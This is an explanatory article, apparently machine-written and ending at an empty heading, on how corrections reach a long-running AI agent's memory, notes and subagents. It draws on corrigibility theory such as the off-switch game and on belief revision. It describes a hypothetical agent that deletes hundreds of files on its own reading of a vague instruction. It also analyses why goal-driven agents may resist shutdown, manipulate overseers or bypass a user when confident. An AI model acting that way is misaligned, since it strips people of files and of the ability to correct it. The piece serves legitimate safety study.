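# Correcting an AI agent's interpretation of its task after deployment

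## What a standing interpretation is and where an agent keeps it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running code. People give agents instructions in ordinary language, which leaves many details open. An agent that works for weeks on the instruction "keep the customer list up to date" has to decide who counts as a customer and how old an entry may get. A standing interpretation is the reading of an instruction that an agent has settled on and keeps acting on, whether or not the agent has written it down. A correction is a message or event that shows the agent that its interpretation is wrong and, usually, what the right one is.

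A user can easily correct a single chatbot answer by explaining the mistake and asking again. An agent that has worked from a misreading for weeks has usually copied it into notes, passed it to other agents and acted on it, so explaining the mistake is only part of the correction. How much work remains depends on how agents store text from one piece of work to the next.

### How an agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text. The program around it lets the model request operations, called tools, such as opening or deleting a file. The program carries out each request and appends the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request. The context window is the text the model can read when it chooses its next step. Text outside the window doesn't affect that step.

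Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, explains how this loop extends over weeks. An "always-on" agent is asleep most of the time. An event, such as a message or a scheduled task, starts a run, in which the agent does a piece of work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The run takes place inside a session, the transcript of messages and tool calls. If a session outgrows the context window, the program can compact it by having a model summarize the earlier part, and work continues from the summary. The summary can omit details, including corrections.

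None of this changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. Developers can train a model further on new material, but far more often, as Bronsdon points out in *The State of Agent Memory* (2026), they give it the information it needs when it needs it. In Bronsdon's example, a system outside the model stores the line "user is vegetarian" about a ChatGPT user and passes it to each new conversation, while the model itself has learned nothing. In most deployments, then, whatever an agent has "learned" about its task is in text outside the weights. This should make correction easier, since people can read and edit text, but the text is stored in several places, and the model receives each part at a different time.

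Two kinds of file carry text from one session to the next. An instruction file holds standing rules, usually written by people, and the program loads it when a session starts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, this file is called CLAUDE.md. A memory store holds what the agent saved in earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves notes about the user, corrections and approaches the user has confirmed, ongoing work, and where to find outside information. At the start of every conversation, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the store's index, whichever comes first. The agent opens the detailed notes only when it needs them.

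Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps saved notes until the user or the agent edits or deletes them, so a note can outlast the conversation that would show where it came from. The agent treats instruction files and notes as context and is not guaranteed to follow them. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the agent may pick one arbitrarily, so a user who adds the right rule without deleting the wrong one may find that the agent still follows the wrong one. According to Anthropic's support pages, the program does not reread the instruction file on each turn, so it picks up an edit made during a session only when the user compacts the session, opens the file through the memory command, or starts a new session.

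An agent can also start subagents, other agents that do part of its task. The parent agent writes a brief, and the subagent works from it in its own context window. The subagent then returns a summary, typically of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, so the parent may see little of how the subagent applied the brief. In Claude Code, a subagent does not receive the main conversation's saved notes unless it is a fork, a copy that inherits the parent's whole conversation.

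Other systems let several agents share one store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a shared store with an audit log that shows developers which agent and session a memory came from. Developers can also restore an earlier version of a memory. Netflix uses the store to carry corrections people make mid-conversation into later sessions. The log supplies part of the provenance a correction needs, which is the record of where a stored statement came from and what it was inferred from. Knowing which session wrote a note is not enough to tell which earlier note it was based on.

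### The shared drive

Suppose a user at a small firm tells an office agent to "keep the shared drive tidy". On the first day the agent finds folders full of old drafts, decides that tidying means deleting files nobody has opened for 90 days, and saves this as a rule. Over the next two weeks it derives further notes from the rule, for example that the folder of 2023 tenders is clutter and that the nightly backup can skip the archive because its contents will be deleted anyway. It briefs two subagents, one for the finance folders and one for marketing, and the three agents delete several hundred files. In week three the user notices and writes that "tidy" meant filing documents in the right folders and never deleting them.

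Nothing in this story requires a malfunction. Deleting stale files is one of the things people do mean by tidying, and two weeks without a complaint could pass for agreement. By week three the old reading lives in six places:

| Place | What it contains in the example | When it can affect the work again |
|---|---|---|
| Session text | The agent's messages and plans about the 90-day rule | At every step while the text is in the context window |
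| Compaction summary | A line such as "Task: delete files unopened for 90 days" | At every step after compaction |
| Saved rule | The 90-day rule in the memory store | In any later session that loads it |
| Derived notes | "The 2023 tenders are clutter"; "backups can skip the archive" | Whenever an agent opens them |
| Subagents' briefs | Orders to delete old finance and marketing files | While the subagents run, or when the agent reuses a brief |
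| The changed drive | Gaps where files used to be | Whenever a person or an agent looks for a file |

The user's message appears only in the session text, beside what is left of two weeks' work that assumed the opposite. The compaction summary may be worse, because it can present the agent's own reading as the user's request. If the summary drops the words "keep the shared drive tidy", it also loses the evidence that deletion was the agent's idea. The notes derived from the rule are harder to find than the rule itself. The one about the tenders mentions neither tidiness nor 90 days, so a search for the rule's wording will miss it. The drive could also lead an agent back to the old reading, because an agent that inspects it in week five will find hardly any old files and might assume that this is the firm's convention.

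Anthropic's definition of "memory" covers only two of the six places in this table, the saved rule and the derived notes. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's research, explains that Anthropic uses the word only for knowledge that an agent gains from experience and keeps across sessions. The definition excludes changes to the weights, what a model picks up within one conversation, and compaction. A tool that edits the memory store doesn't change what is kept in the other four places.

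Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) take a wider view in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of the research literature. They consider all "persistent state", which includes task lists, permissions and credentials as well as memories, and they want effects outside the system to stay traceable to the records that authorised them. They also distinguish facts, which the agent reasons over as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. The 90-day rule works as a preference, although the user never had that preference.

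A standing interpretation can form gradually, without any one identifiable decision. Ding and colleagues describe a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many turns until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. No single turn looks like the mistake, so it is hard for the user to say what to withdraw.

### Five meanings of "corrected"

If the user asks in week four whether the correction worked, the honest reply depends on which of these the user has in mind:

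- The agent acknowledges the correction. It replies that "tidy" means filing and that it will not delete anything.
- The agent acts on the correction now. Its next steps in the same session move files into folders.
- The agent acts on it in later sessions. The following Monday, with a fresh context window, it still files and does not delete.
- The agent removes what it derived from the old reading, including the notes about tenders and backups and the orders to the subagents. Some systems keep such records but mark them as no longer valid, a practice called soft revocation.
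- The agent repairs the effects. It restores the files from a backup or, where no backup exists, takes a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of one that nobody can simply erase. Asking a client for another copy of a contract would be an example.

Success in one sense guarantees little about the others. An agent can apologise and then carry on with a deletion it had already planned. It can stop deleting today and start again on Monday, because the new session loads the saved rule but not the user's message. This is a relapse, a return to behaviour governed by a withdrawn interpretation. An agent can also replace the rule but still skip the archive in the nightly backup. Success in a later sense on the list doesn't guarantee success in the earlier ones either. For example, an agent that restores every file but keeps the rule will sooner or later delete the files again.

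Each sense needs its own test. Reading the agent's reply is enough to check acknowledgement, and watching its next few actions shows whether it complies now. Testing later compliance requires a new session that starts from whatever the old one saved. Checking removal requires opening the store and the briefs, and checking repair requires a test environment in which the agent's earlier actions left real traces. All of this also presupposes corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction without resisting it or working around it.

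### What the research literature covers

Research effort is very uneven across these senses. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works, nearly all from 2023 to 2026, by the operations on stored state that each mainly deals with. A work could count under several operations. Of the 435, 269 dealt with retrieving state, 200 with writing it, 127 with updating it, 88 with auditing it (reconstructing which records led to an action) and 66 with forgetting it. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, which reverses the decisions and side effects that a bad record caused.

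The survey presents these counts as "scoping estimates, not a census", and the selection was far from random. However, the selection worked against the result, because most of the search rounds targeted work on rollback, deletion, permissions and related subjects. Those rounds made the collection more than four times as large but raised the share of works on the governance side only from about a sixth to about a third. The labels look fairly dependable, since a second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, reached a pooled agreement of 0.82 on the operations. The share of each year's works that touched on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though rollback alone stayed below 10%.

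The middling figure for updating probably makes the field look better than it is. Ding and colleagues find that systems that replace a record rarely re-examine the summaries, skills and commitments derived from the old version. Deletion has a similar limit, because it edits one representation of a record and can leave the same content in an earlier summary. In the office example, the agent would have a correct rule about filing but still have a note that the tenders are clutter. The 27 works on rollback group together reverting a stored fact, reversing a half-finished workflow and undoing an effect in the outside world, and the last of these is rarer still, according to the survey. No work in the collection reports how often agents recover from bad stored state, or what resources recovery takes.

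The neglect can reasonably be defended: most of what agents store may be disposable, and overwriting a wrong preference takes less work than building machinery to reverse it. Ding and colleagues raise this objection and accept it where the state is short-lived. They argue that the omission needs a justification where an agent keeps the state and acts on it with consequences. The shared drive is such a case, because overwriting the 90-day rule is quick but doesn't restore the deleted files.

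### Misread instructions, changed instructions and outdated facts

The user in the example is correcting a misreading, because "tidy" never meant deletion. If the user had asked for deletion on the first day and changed the policy in week three, they could have sent the same message, but the agent's earlier work would have been right when the agent did it, and the user would have no claim to a repair. A third kind of correction updates an outdated fact. Bronsdon describes an agent that reported a vendor approval as still pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it. The agent had not misunderstood any instruction, but a fact it had stored was out of date.

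The cases also differ in how the error can be found. An agent can often check a doubtful fact for itself. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a technique called "dreaming", in which the agent reviews its logs in idle time to organise its memory and correct mistakes. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, gives an example from a test in which Claude played the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had noted down the wrong location for a building, and the note repeatedly led it into the same trap on the map. After a round of dreaming, in which it compared the note with the original session log, it rewrote the note and got through. The office agent could not have corrected its error this way before week three, because its log would have contained only the words "keep the shared drive tidy", which fit the wrong reading as well as the right one.

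A changed instruction is also easier to handle because new text replaces the old, so the agent can often just follow the latest version. Correcting a misreading, however, leaves the original instruction unchanged. If the agent loses the correction and rereads the instruction, it may well conclude again that tidying means deleting.

Most of the available experiments test changed instructions or outdated facts, perhaps because the experimenter can write both versions in advance and score the result against them. These experiments are partly indirect evidence about misreadings. If a model keeps following a rule that the user has explicitly replaced, there is little reason to expect it to do better after the user corrects a misreading, since the old text remains in the same places. Passing such a test is weaker evidence about how an agent would handle a corrected misreading, because it can pass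 without having to question the work it did before the change or avoid misreading the same words again.

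## Theory: when an agent has reason to accept a correction

When the user writes in week three that "tidy" meant filing, the message helps only if the agent treats it as a reason to change course. Before language-model agents existed, theorists studied this question mostly through a cruder form of correction, the off switch. The agents in their models choose actions by calculating how good the results will be. Language models don't choose this way, but the calculation shows what an agent would have to believe to have reason to accept a correction.

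### Why a fixed goal is a reason to resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and lists four minimum conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or creates other agents, so those agents must be corrigible too. In the office example, this last condition applies to the subagents deleting finance and marketing files.

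Most goals give an agent a reason to violate these conditions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Suppose the office agent's function, U, counts stale files deleted, and the user wants to replace it with U*, which counts files in the right folder. The agent evaluates this proposal with U, the only function it has. If it accepts, it will delete fewer stale files in future, so accepting scores lower than refusing. This gives the agent a reason to prevent the change, even if it has no survival instinct or dislike of being corrected. Telling it that the user meant U* all along doesn't help, because U doesn't depend on what the user meant.

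Soares and colleagues tried to remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown by adding a reward for shutting down after someone presses a button. They proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will give up some reward elsewhere to stop people pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will do the same to get the button pressed, and might even do harm to alarm its programmers. Setting the reward equal to what the agent could have earned by carrying on makes it indifferent, which solves the simplest version of the problem. They were more sceptical of penalties for deception, since the agent would still have a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty's definition missed.

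*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference alongside two other approaches. One is to build agents that behave as if nobody will ever shut them down or modify them, so they have no reason to prevent it. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its objective and let it learn the objective from people. This last approach is the most relevant to misread instructions, because an agent that reads "keep the shared drive tidy" doesn't know exactly what the user wants.

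### The off-switch game

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework from 2016, turns this idea into a game. A human and a robot share one objective, the human's, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, who also devised CIRL, boiled the problem down to a single decision. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. U is now a number the robot doesn't know, and the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. It can do one of three things:

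- It can act at once without consulting the human. On average this is worth E[U], the expected value of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. A rational human who knows U lets the robot proceed if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative. The robot therefore gets U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Since max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. Here, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is above or below zero.

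Suppose the office agent thinks deleting old files is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. Deleting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected damage the user's veto prevents.

This advantage depends on the agent's doubt and the user's judgment. Suppose the probability that deletion is right is p, and p is at least one half. Asking a user who is always right then gains 10 × (1 - p) over acting, which falls to zero when p reaches 1. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, the gain becomes 10 × (1 - p - e), so asking is better only if the user is less likely to be wrong than the agent.

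| Agent's confidence that deletion is right | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking a user who never errs | Value of asking a user who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An agent that is 95% sure of its reading would therefore expect to do better by bypassing this user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error is more favourable to the user than a flat 10% rate, because it assumes people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher, but the trade-off is the same. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.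 In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon model a human who sends messages about their preferences and makes several kinds of mistakes. They again find that the agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

The human's decision also has to depend on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. Similarly, an agent that dismisses the user's complaints as moodiness sees little connection between them and U, so it has little reason to wait for the user's decision.

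### Errors the agent doesn't know about

The proof assumes that the agent's uncertainty is of the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it isn't. In Carey's game, a risky action is worth either 2 or -50, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. The human knows which case holds and recommends an action. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the agent values the risky action at 2 or 54. This agent is still uncertain, but it prefers the risky action in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. The true result is -50 in half of these games, or 5% of all games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human recommends.

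Adding an off switch that the agent is free to ignore changes nothing. Hard-coding the agent to obey the switch raises the value of the game to 0.9, unless the agent can find a route that avoids the switch. Carey then tries the known fixes. A large reward for shutting down makes healthy agents shut down too. Indifference works if the detour around the switch is slightly worse for the agent than the direct route, and fails if it is slightly better.

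Another of Carey's examples is closer to a misread instruction. An agent watches a human and takes over only if it has predicted the human's choices accurately. If its model of the world has a single category for a good action and a bad one, its predictions will be perfect, and it may then perform the bad action forever. An office agent that classed every removal of a file from a cluttered folder as "clearing" would have this problem. It could watch the user move a contract to its proper place and count that as support for the deletion rule.

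All of this is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list mis-specified models among the topics for further study. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when something else has already gone wrong. The paper proposes combining a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that watches for shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within CIRL. This is a good way to stop an agent, but it helps less with changing the agent's interpretation of its task, because the module can halt the deletions without any information about what "tidy" means.

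### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, raised a different objection. In the off-switch game, the agent defers because the human knows something it doesn't. An agent in that position might do better to learn what the human knows, by observation or questioning, and then decide for itself. Once it had learned all it thought it could, it would have no further reason to defer. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly concede in their conclusion that an agent with other sources of information about the objective may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources and then make up its own mind.

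*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley with the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, and it could ask people about colours for years without finding out that nobody wants the paperclips. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* distinguishes getting an agent to learn what people want from getting it to act on that knowledge. Learning is the easy step, since even a permanently misaligned agent would find the knowledge useful.

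Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that an agent which has learned what people want no longer needs correcting. They say the critics are asking for a reasoner that lets people change its mind indefinitely, even after it has good grounds to think they are confused. If the agent has become certain of something false, the fault lies in its starting assumptions or its model of people, which is Carey's problem.

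This reply seems logically right, but it offers little reassurance to the user of the shared drive. An agent can't tell from its own certainty whether it is right, and the user can't easily tell either until files go missing. The reply also works best when the objective doesn't change. What the firm wants from its shared drive may change every few months, so an agent that finished learning in week two would be out of date by spring even if it had learned correctly.

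### A correction as evidence about the instruction

The off-switch game is about whether to ask. In week three the user has already volunteered the answer, and the question is how much it should change the agent's confidence. Suppose again that the user is wrong 10% of the time. An agent that was 60% confident it should delete should drop to about 14% after the user says that "tidy" never meant deleting. An agent that was 95% confident should drop only to 68%, and would carry on deleting. A second message would bring it down to 19% if the agent counted it as independent evidence. An agent that started at 100% would stay there no matter how many messages the user sent.

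Fourteen days without a complaint can raise the agent's confidence that the user is satisfied with the deletions from 60% to 95%. This happens if the agent assumes that a user who objected would have complained on any given day with probability one in six, and that a satisfied user never complains. In the example, the user was quiet because they hadn't noticed the deletions. The agent does the arithmetic properly but starts from a bad assumption about what silence means, so the agent becomes hard to correct without having learned anything about the user's wishes.

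Ordinary behaviour can be uninformative too. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses agents that infer a person's goal from the person's actions. If an action is the best choice under two different goals, the agent can remain uncertain about the true goal even when the person acts perfectly. A user who empties the recycle bin every Friday could favour deletion or filing. Actions like this should leave both goals possible, however many the agent sees.

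The correct interpretation must also be among those the agent can consider. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that modify themselves and drop distinctions that seem useless for the task they are scored on. If an agent can no longer represent a concept, it treats corrections that rely on that concept as noise or isolated exceptions. The paper presents this as a theoretical category with illustrations and does not claim to have found it in deployed systems.

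The idea of an isolated exception is also useful for ordinary misreadings. Suppose the user had written only "don't delete the 2023 tenders". The agent could treat this as a new command, add the tenders to a list of protected folders, and go on deleting everything else. Or it could treat the message as evidence about what "tidy" meant from the start. It would then consider why a user who wanted old files deleted would object to this deletion, and become less confident in the whole 90-day rule. Only this second response gives the agent a reason to reconsider the nightly backup, which the user never mentioned.

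Neither response is always correct. Sometimes the tenders are an exception, and an agent that abandoned its whole approach after every small complaint would be tiring to work with. But to weigh the two explanations, the agent needs the original instruction and a record that the 90-day rule was a guess. If compaction has dropped both, the agent will tend to act as if it were certain, even if it expressed doubts on the first day.

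### How well the theory fits language models

A language model doesn't contain a list of candidate utility functions with a probability for each, or compute the expected value of deleting a file. Researchers can ask it how confident it is, but the number it gives may not match how it acts. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about an office agent built on such a model. The percentages above are a standard to compare the agent with rather than a description of it.

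An agent can also have reasons to defer other than uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, with the agent choosing between acting on its own ("play") and deferring to oversight ("ask"). The original game is a special case with one step, but here the agent asks because it has learned from a pattern of rewards that favors asking. This looks closer to how developers train language models, which they can reward for pausing and checking. But a trained habit may not carry over to situations unlike those in training, such as the fifteenth day of a task that nobody has complained about.

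Resistance may not require calculation either. Fortune (2026) covered a University of California study of models that acted to preserve one another, and the researchers suggest that the models could be reproducing patterns learned from human data. If so, an agent could resist a correction even though nobody gave it a fixed goal to protect. The office agent, though, is more likely to fail to follow a correction simply because it reads a page of its own notes about the 90-day rule and one sentence from the user, then continues in the style of the notes.

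Even so, the theory suggests two behaviours that experimenters can look for without knowing what goes on inside the model. An agent that handled interpretations well would ask before acting when two readings led to very different results, such as filing and deletion. After a correction, it would also revise its other conclusions that depended on the same reading, even if the user hadn't mentioned them.

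### The developers' published rules

Since developers can't rely on a theorem, several have written down how their models should respond to people who redirect them. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for ranking and reconciling instructions. If two instructions of equal authority contradict each other, the later one supersedes the earlier one. This rule covers a changed instruction but not a correction to the agent's reading of one. For example, "never delete anything" doesn't contradict an earlier instruction to "keep the shared drive tidy"; it conflicts only with the agent's reading of that instruction as permission to delete files.

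*Claude's constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026 edition) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models and is used directly in training them. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to "oversee and correct its values and behavior" during the current period of AI development, and to prioritise this even over ethics. It gives this priority because current models can make mistakes or act harmfully because of mistaken beliefs, not because it considers oversight ultimately more important than ethics.

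That is close to Carey's argument. If the agent's values might be wrong in ways it can't detect, its acceptance of correction shouldn't depend on whether the correction fits those values. But Carey wanted a separate module that people could verify, whereas Anthropic trains the priority into the same model whose judgment is in doubt, so a flaw in training could affect both the priority and the judgment.

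Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models in September 2026. The code would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, and to communicate in ways people can understand, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The AI would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure, a rule meant for systems that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. The 37-page draft is intended to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is little evidence of how Microsoft's models behave today.

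The user of the shared drive needs more than a ban on resisting correction. The office agent could obey that ban perfectly by stopping when told to, and still believe that tidying means deleting. Models may not meet even this requirement. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an automated way to check models against their developers' specifications, noted that nobody had yet audited adherence systematically.

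### Holding firm and giving way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent that is overconfident about what people want will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective. This applies well beyond off switches. They also found that making an agent defer reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. An office agent can do thousands of things to a shared drive, and answering a question about each of them might take the user as much work as tidying the drive by hand.

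This tension is greater for an agent that works for weeks. Agents can drift away from an assigned goal over a long run, so developers want them to hold on to it through distractions and long stretches without contact. But an agent that holds firmly to its interpretation of the goal is also harder to correct when that interpretation is wrong. If the agent gives way easily, a mistaken user or a stranger posing as the user can talk it out of a correct interpretation, which also does harm.

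The off-switch calculation suggests two ways to ease the tension, though neither removes it. The first is to give different sources different weight. A message from the user who assigned the task deserves more weight than a line in a document on the drive saying that staff must delete old files. If the agent thinks that line is as likely to be wrong as right, the agent should ignore it. Weighting sources this way requires the agent to know who wrote what, and its notes may not record that.

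The second is to require less evidence for stopping than for going ahead. The example so far has assumed that a wrong deletion does as much harm as a right one does good. If the firm has no backup and the loss from a wrong deletion is 50 instead of 10, the agent needs to be more than 83% confident before deleting is better than doing nothing. A pause causes only some delay, so the agent can pause on a doubtful objection and then check with the user. It should require much better evidence before accepting a "correction" that tells it to start deleting.

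## Theory: what a retraction has to remove or reverse

Even if the office agent fully accepts the user's correction in week three, it still has to work out which of the notes, briefs and deletions that came from the old reading to remove or reverse. Dropping only the 90-day rule would leave them all in place, while wiping its memory would also erase things it learned over the two weeks that have nothing to do with the rule. Since the 1980s, logicians have studied how to change a set of beliefs in this way, under the name belief revision.

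### Adding, removing and replacing beliefs

The standard model comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, and philosophers call it AGM after its three originators. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which also contains everything that follows logically from them. No real agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, but the idealisation keeps the logic manageable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three operations on such a set:

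- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever now follows from it. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, together with enough other sentences that the remainder no longer implies p.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes enough to keep the set consistent. It amounts to contracting by "not p" and then expanding by p, so K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

A user who writes "forget the 90-day rule" is asking for a contraction. The message in week three also explains what "tidy" meant, so it asks for a revision. An agent that only adds a line about filing to its notes has made an expansion, so it now has two contradictory rules and may follow either.

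Removing a single sentence often fails because other sentences imply it. Suppose the agent's notes contain three sentences:

1. Delete any file that nobody has opened for 90 days.
2. Nobody has opened the 2023 tenders for 90 days.
3. Delete the 2023 tenders.

If the user objects to the third sentence and the agent removes only that one, the agent can derive it again from the other two, so it has to give up the first or the second as well. Under AGM's guiding idea of minimal change, an agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. Here that leaves two candidates, keeping only the rule or keeping only the observation about the tenders. Logic alone doesn't determine which to choose. In AGM, a selection function picks the best candidates, and the agent keeps the beliefs they have in common.

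Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "entrenchment", roughly how useful they are for explaining and deciding things, and giving up the least entrenched first. This makes sense in science, where people should normally doubt a single measurement before a law of nature, but it could mislead the office agent. The 90-day rule accounts for most of what the agent has done and written for two weeks, so it would be among the last beliefs the agent gave up. The agent would do better to rank its beliefs by source, and give up its own guess before a file date it can check.

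Minimal change can also preserve too much. One formal version of it, the Recovery postulate, requires that if an agent removes a belief and later adds it back, all the original beliefs return. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing she had any children. If the reader then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child, Recovery restores the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. Similarly, suppose the user withdraws permission to delete anything, and a month later allows the agent to delete duplicate photos. An agent that satisfied Recovery would conclude that the 90-day rule was back in force.

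Belief bases avoid this by keeping a list of basic beliefs and treating everything else as derived. A derived belief is dropped automatically when it loses its support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour, but Bob now expects her not to. Two people with the same beliefs, or two memory stores with the same statements, can therefore need different corrections.

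Correcting a misreading also differs from changing an instruction. Suppose an agent knows that a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone reports that the object is a book, the agent should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone reports having just put a book there, the agent shouldn't conclude this, because the magazine may still be there. Logicians call the first case revision, because the agent learns more about the same situation, and the second an update, because the situation has changed. The user's correction of "tidy" therefore calls for a revision that covers the whole two weeks, whereas a new policy would call for an update. One way to keep the two apart is to attach a time to each sentence. A memory entry would then need both the date from which a rule applies and the date the agent wrote it down.

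### Keeping the reasons for each belief

To carry out a contraction, an agent needs a record of which beliefs depend on which. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle developed an influential way to keep this record, the truth maintenance system (TMS). A TMS works alongside a problem solver, the program that draws the inferences, and stores each inference as a justification that links a conclusion to its premises.

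According to Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a truth maintenance system stores five things for each sentence: the sentence itself, a label marking it as believed ("in") or not believed ("out"), the justifications that support it, the justifications that use it as a premise, and whether it is an assumption, a premise or a contradiction. Because the justifications are recorded in both directions, the system can trace a conclusion back to its reasons or an assumption forward to everything that depends on it.

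Suppose the office agent had kept such records. The table below adds two entries to the earlier example. The agent had concluded that a smaller backup disk would be large enough and that the nightly backup could skip a folder of software installers. The IT manager had also told it that another server holds copies of the installers, which gave it a second, separate reason to skip them.

| Entry | Recorded support | After the correction |
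|---|---|---|
| "Tidy" means deleting files unopened for 90 days | The agent's assumption on day one | Out |
| Nobody has opened the 2023 tenders for 90 days | File dates | In |
| The 2023 tenders are clutter | The 90-day reading and the file dates | Out |
| The backup can skip the archive | The 90-day reading and the file dates | Out |
| The smaller backup disk is large enough | The backup skips the archive | Out |
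| The backup can skip the installers | Either the 90-day reading and the file dates, or the IT manager's message | In |
| The marketing subagent should delete old files | The 90-day reading | Out |

The correction then runs as follows:

1. The user's message contradicts the 90-day reading, so the system marks that assumption as out.
2. It looks up every justification that uses the assumption. These justifications no longer work, because one of their premises is out.
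3. For each conclusion they supported, it checks for another justification whose premises are all in. It finds none for the tenders, the archive or the marketing brief, and marks these as out. The note about the installers stays in because of the IT manager's message.
4. It repeats the check for whatever depended on the entries it has just marked as out. The smaller disk was large enough only if the backup skipped the archive, so that conclusion goes too.
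5. It stops when nothing more changes. The file dates were never at risk, because the agent observed them directly.

The system must not count circular support. Suppose the agent recorded in one note that the archive is disposable because the backup skips it, and in another that the backup can skip it because it is disposable. If each note counted as support for the other, the agent could keep both after the original reason no longer held. Every chain of support has to end in an observation or in an assumption the agent still accepts.

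Searching for particular words would work worse, because the notes about the archive and the installers both say that the backup can skip a folder. A search for that phrase would remove both or neither.

The same records help when a complaint is vague. If the user says only that a tender has gone missing, the agent can trace the deletion back to the assumption behind it instead of blaming whatever it did last. *An Assumption-based TMS* (De Kleer, 1986) shows the difference with a puzzle of three two-way choices. Trying every combination took 24 demanding calculations, and undoing the most recent choice first reduced that to 14. De Kleer counts eight of those 14 as easily avoidable, because some followed from changing a choice that had no bearing on the contradiction and others repeated earlier work.

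A TMS also records nogoods, which are combinations of assumptions that led to a contradiction, so that the problem solver doesn't try them again. For the office agent, a record that the user rejected the 90-day reading would keep it from inventing the same rule when it rereads the original instruction. Erasing every trace of an interpretation can therefore be worse than keeping it clearly marked as rejected.

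### Several readings at once

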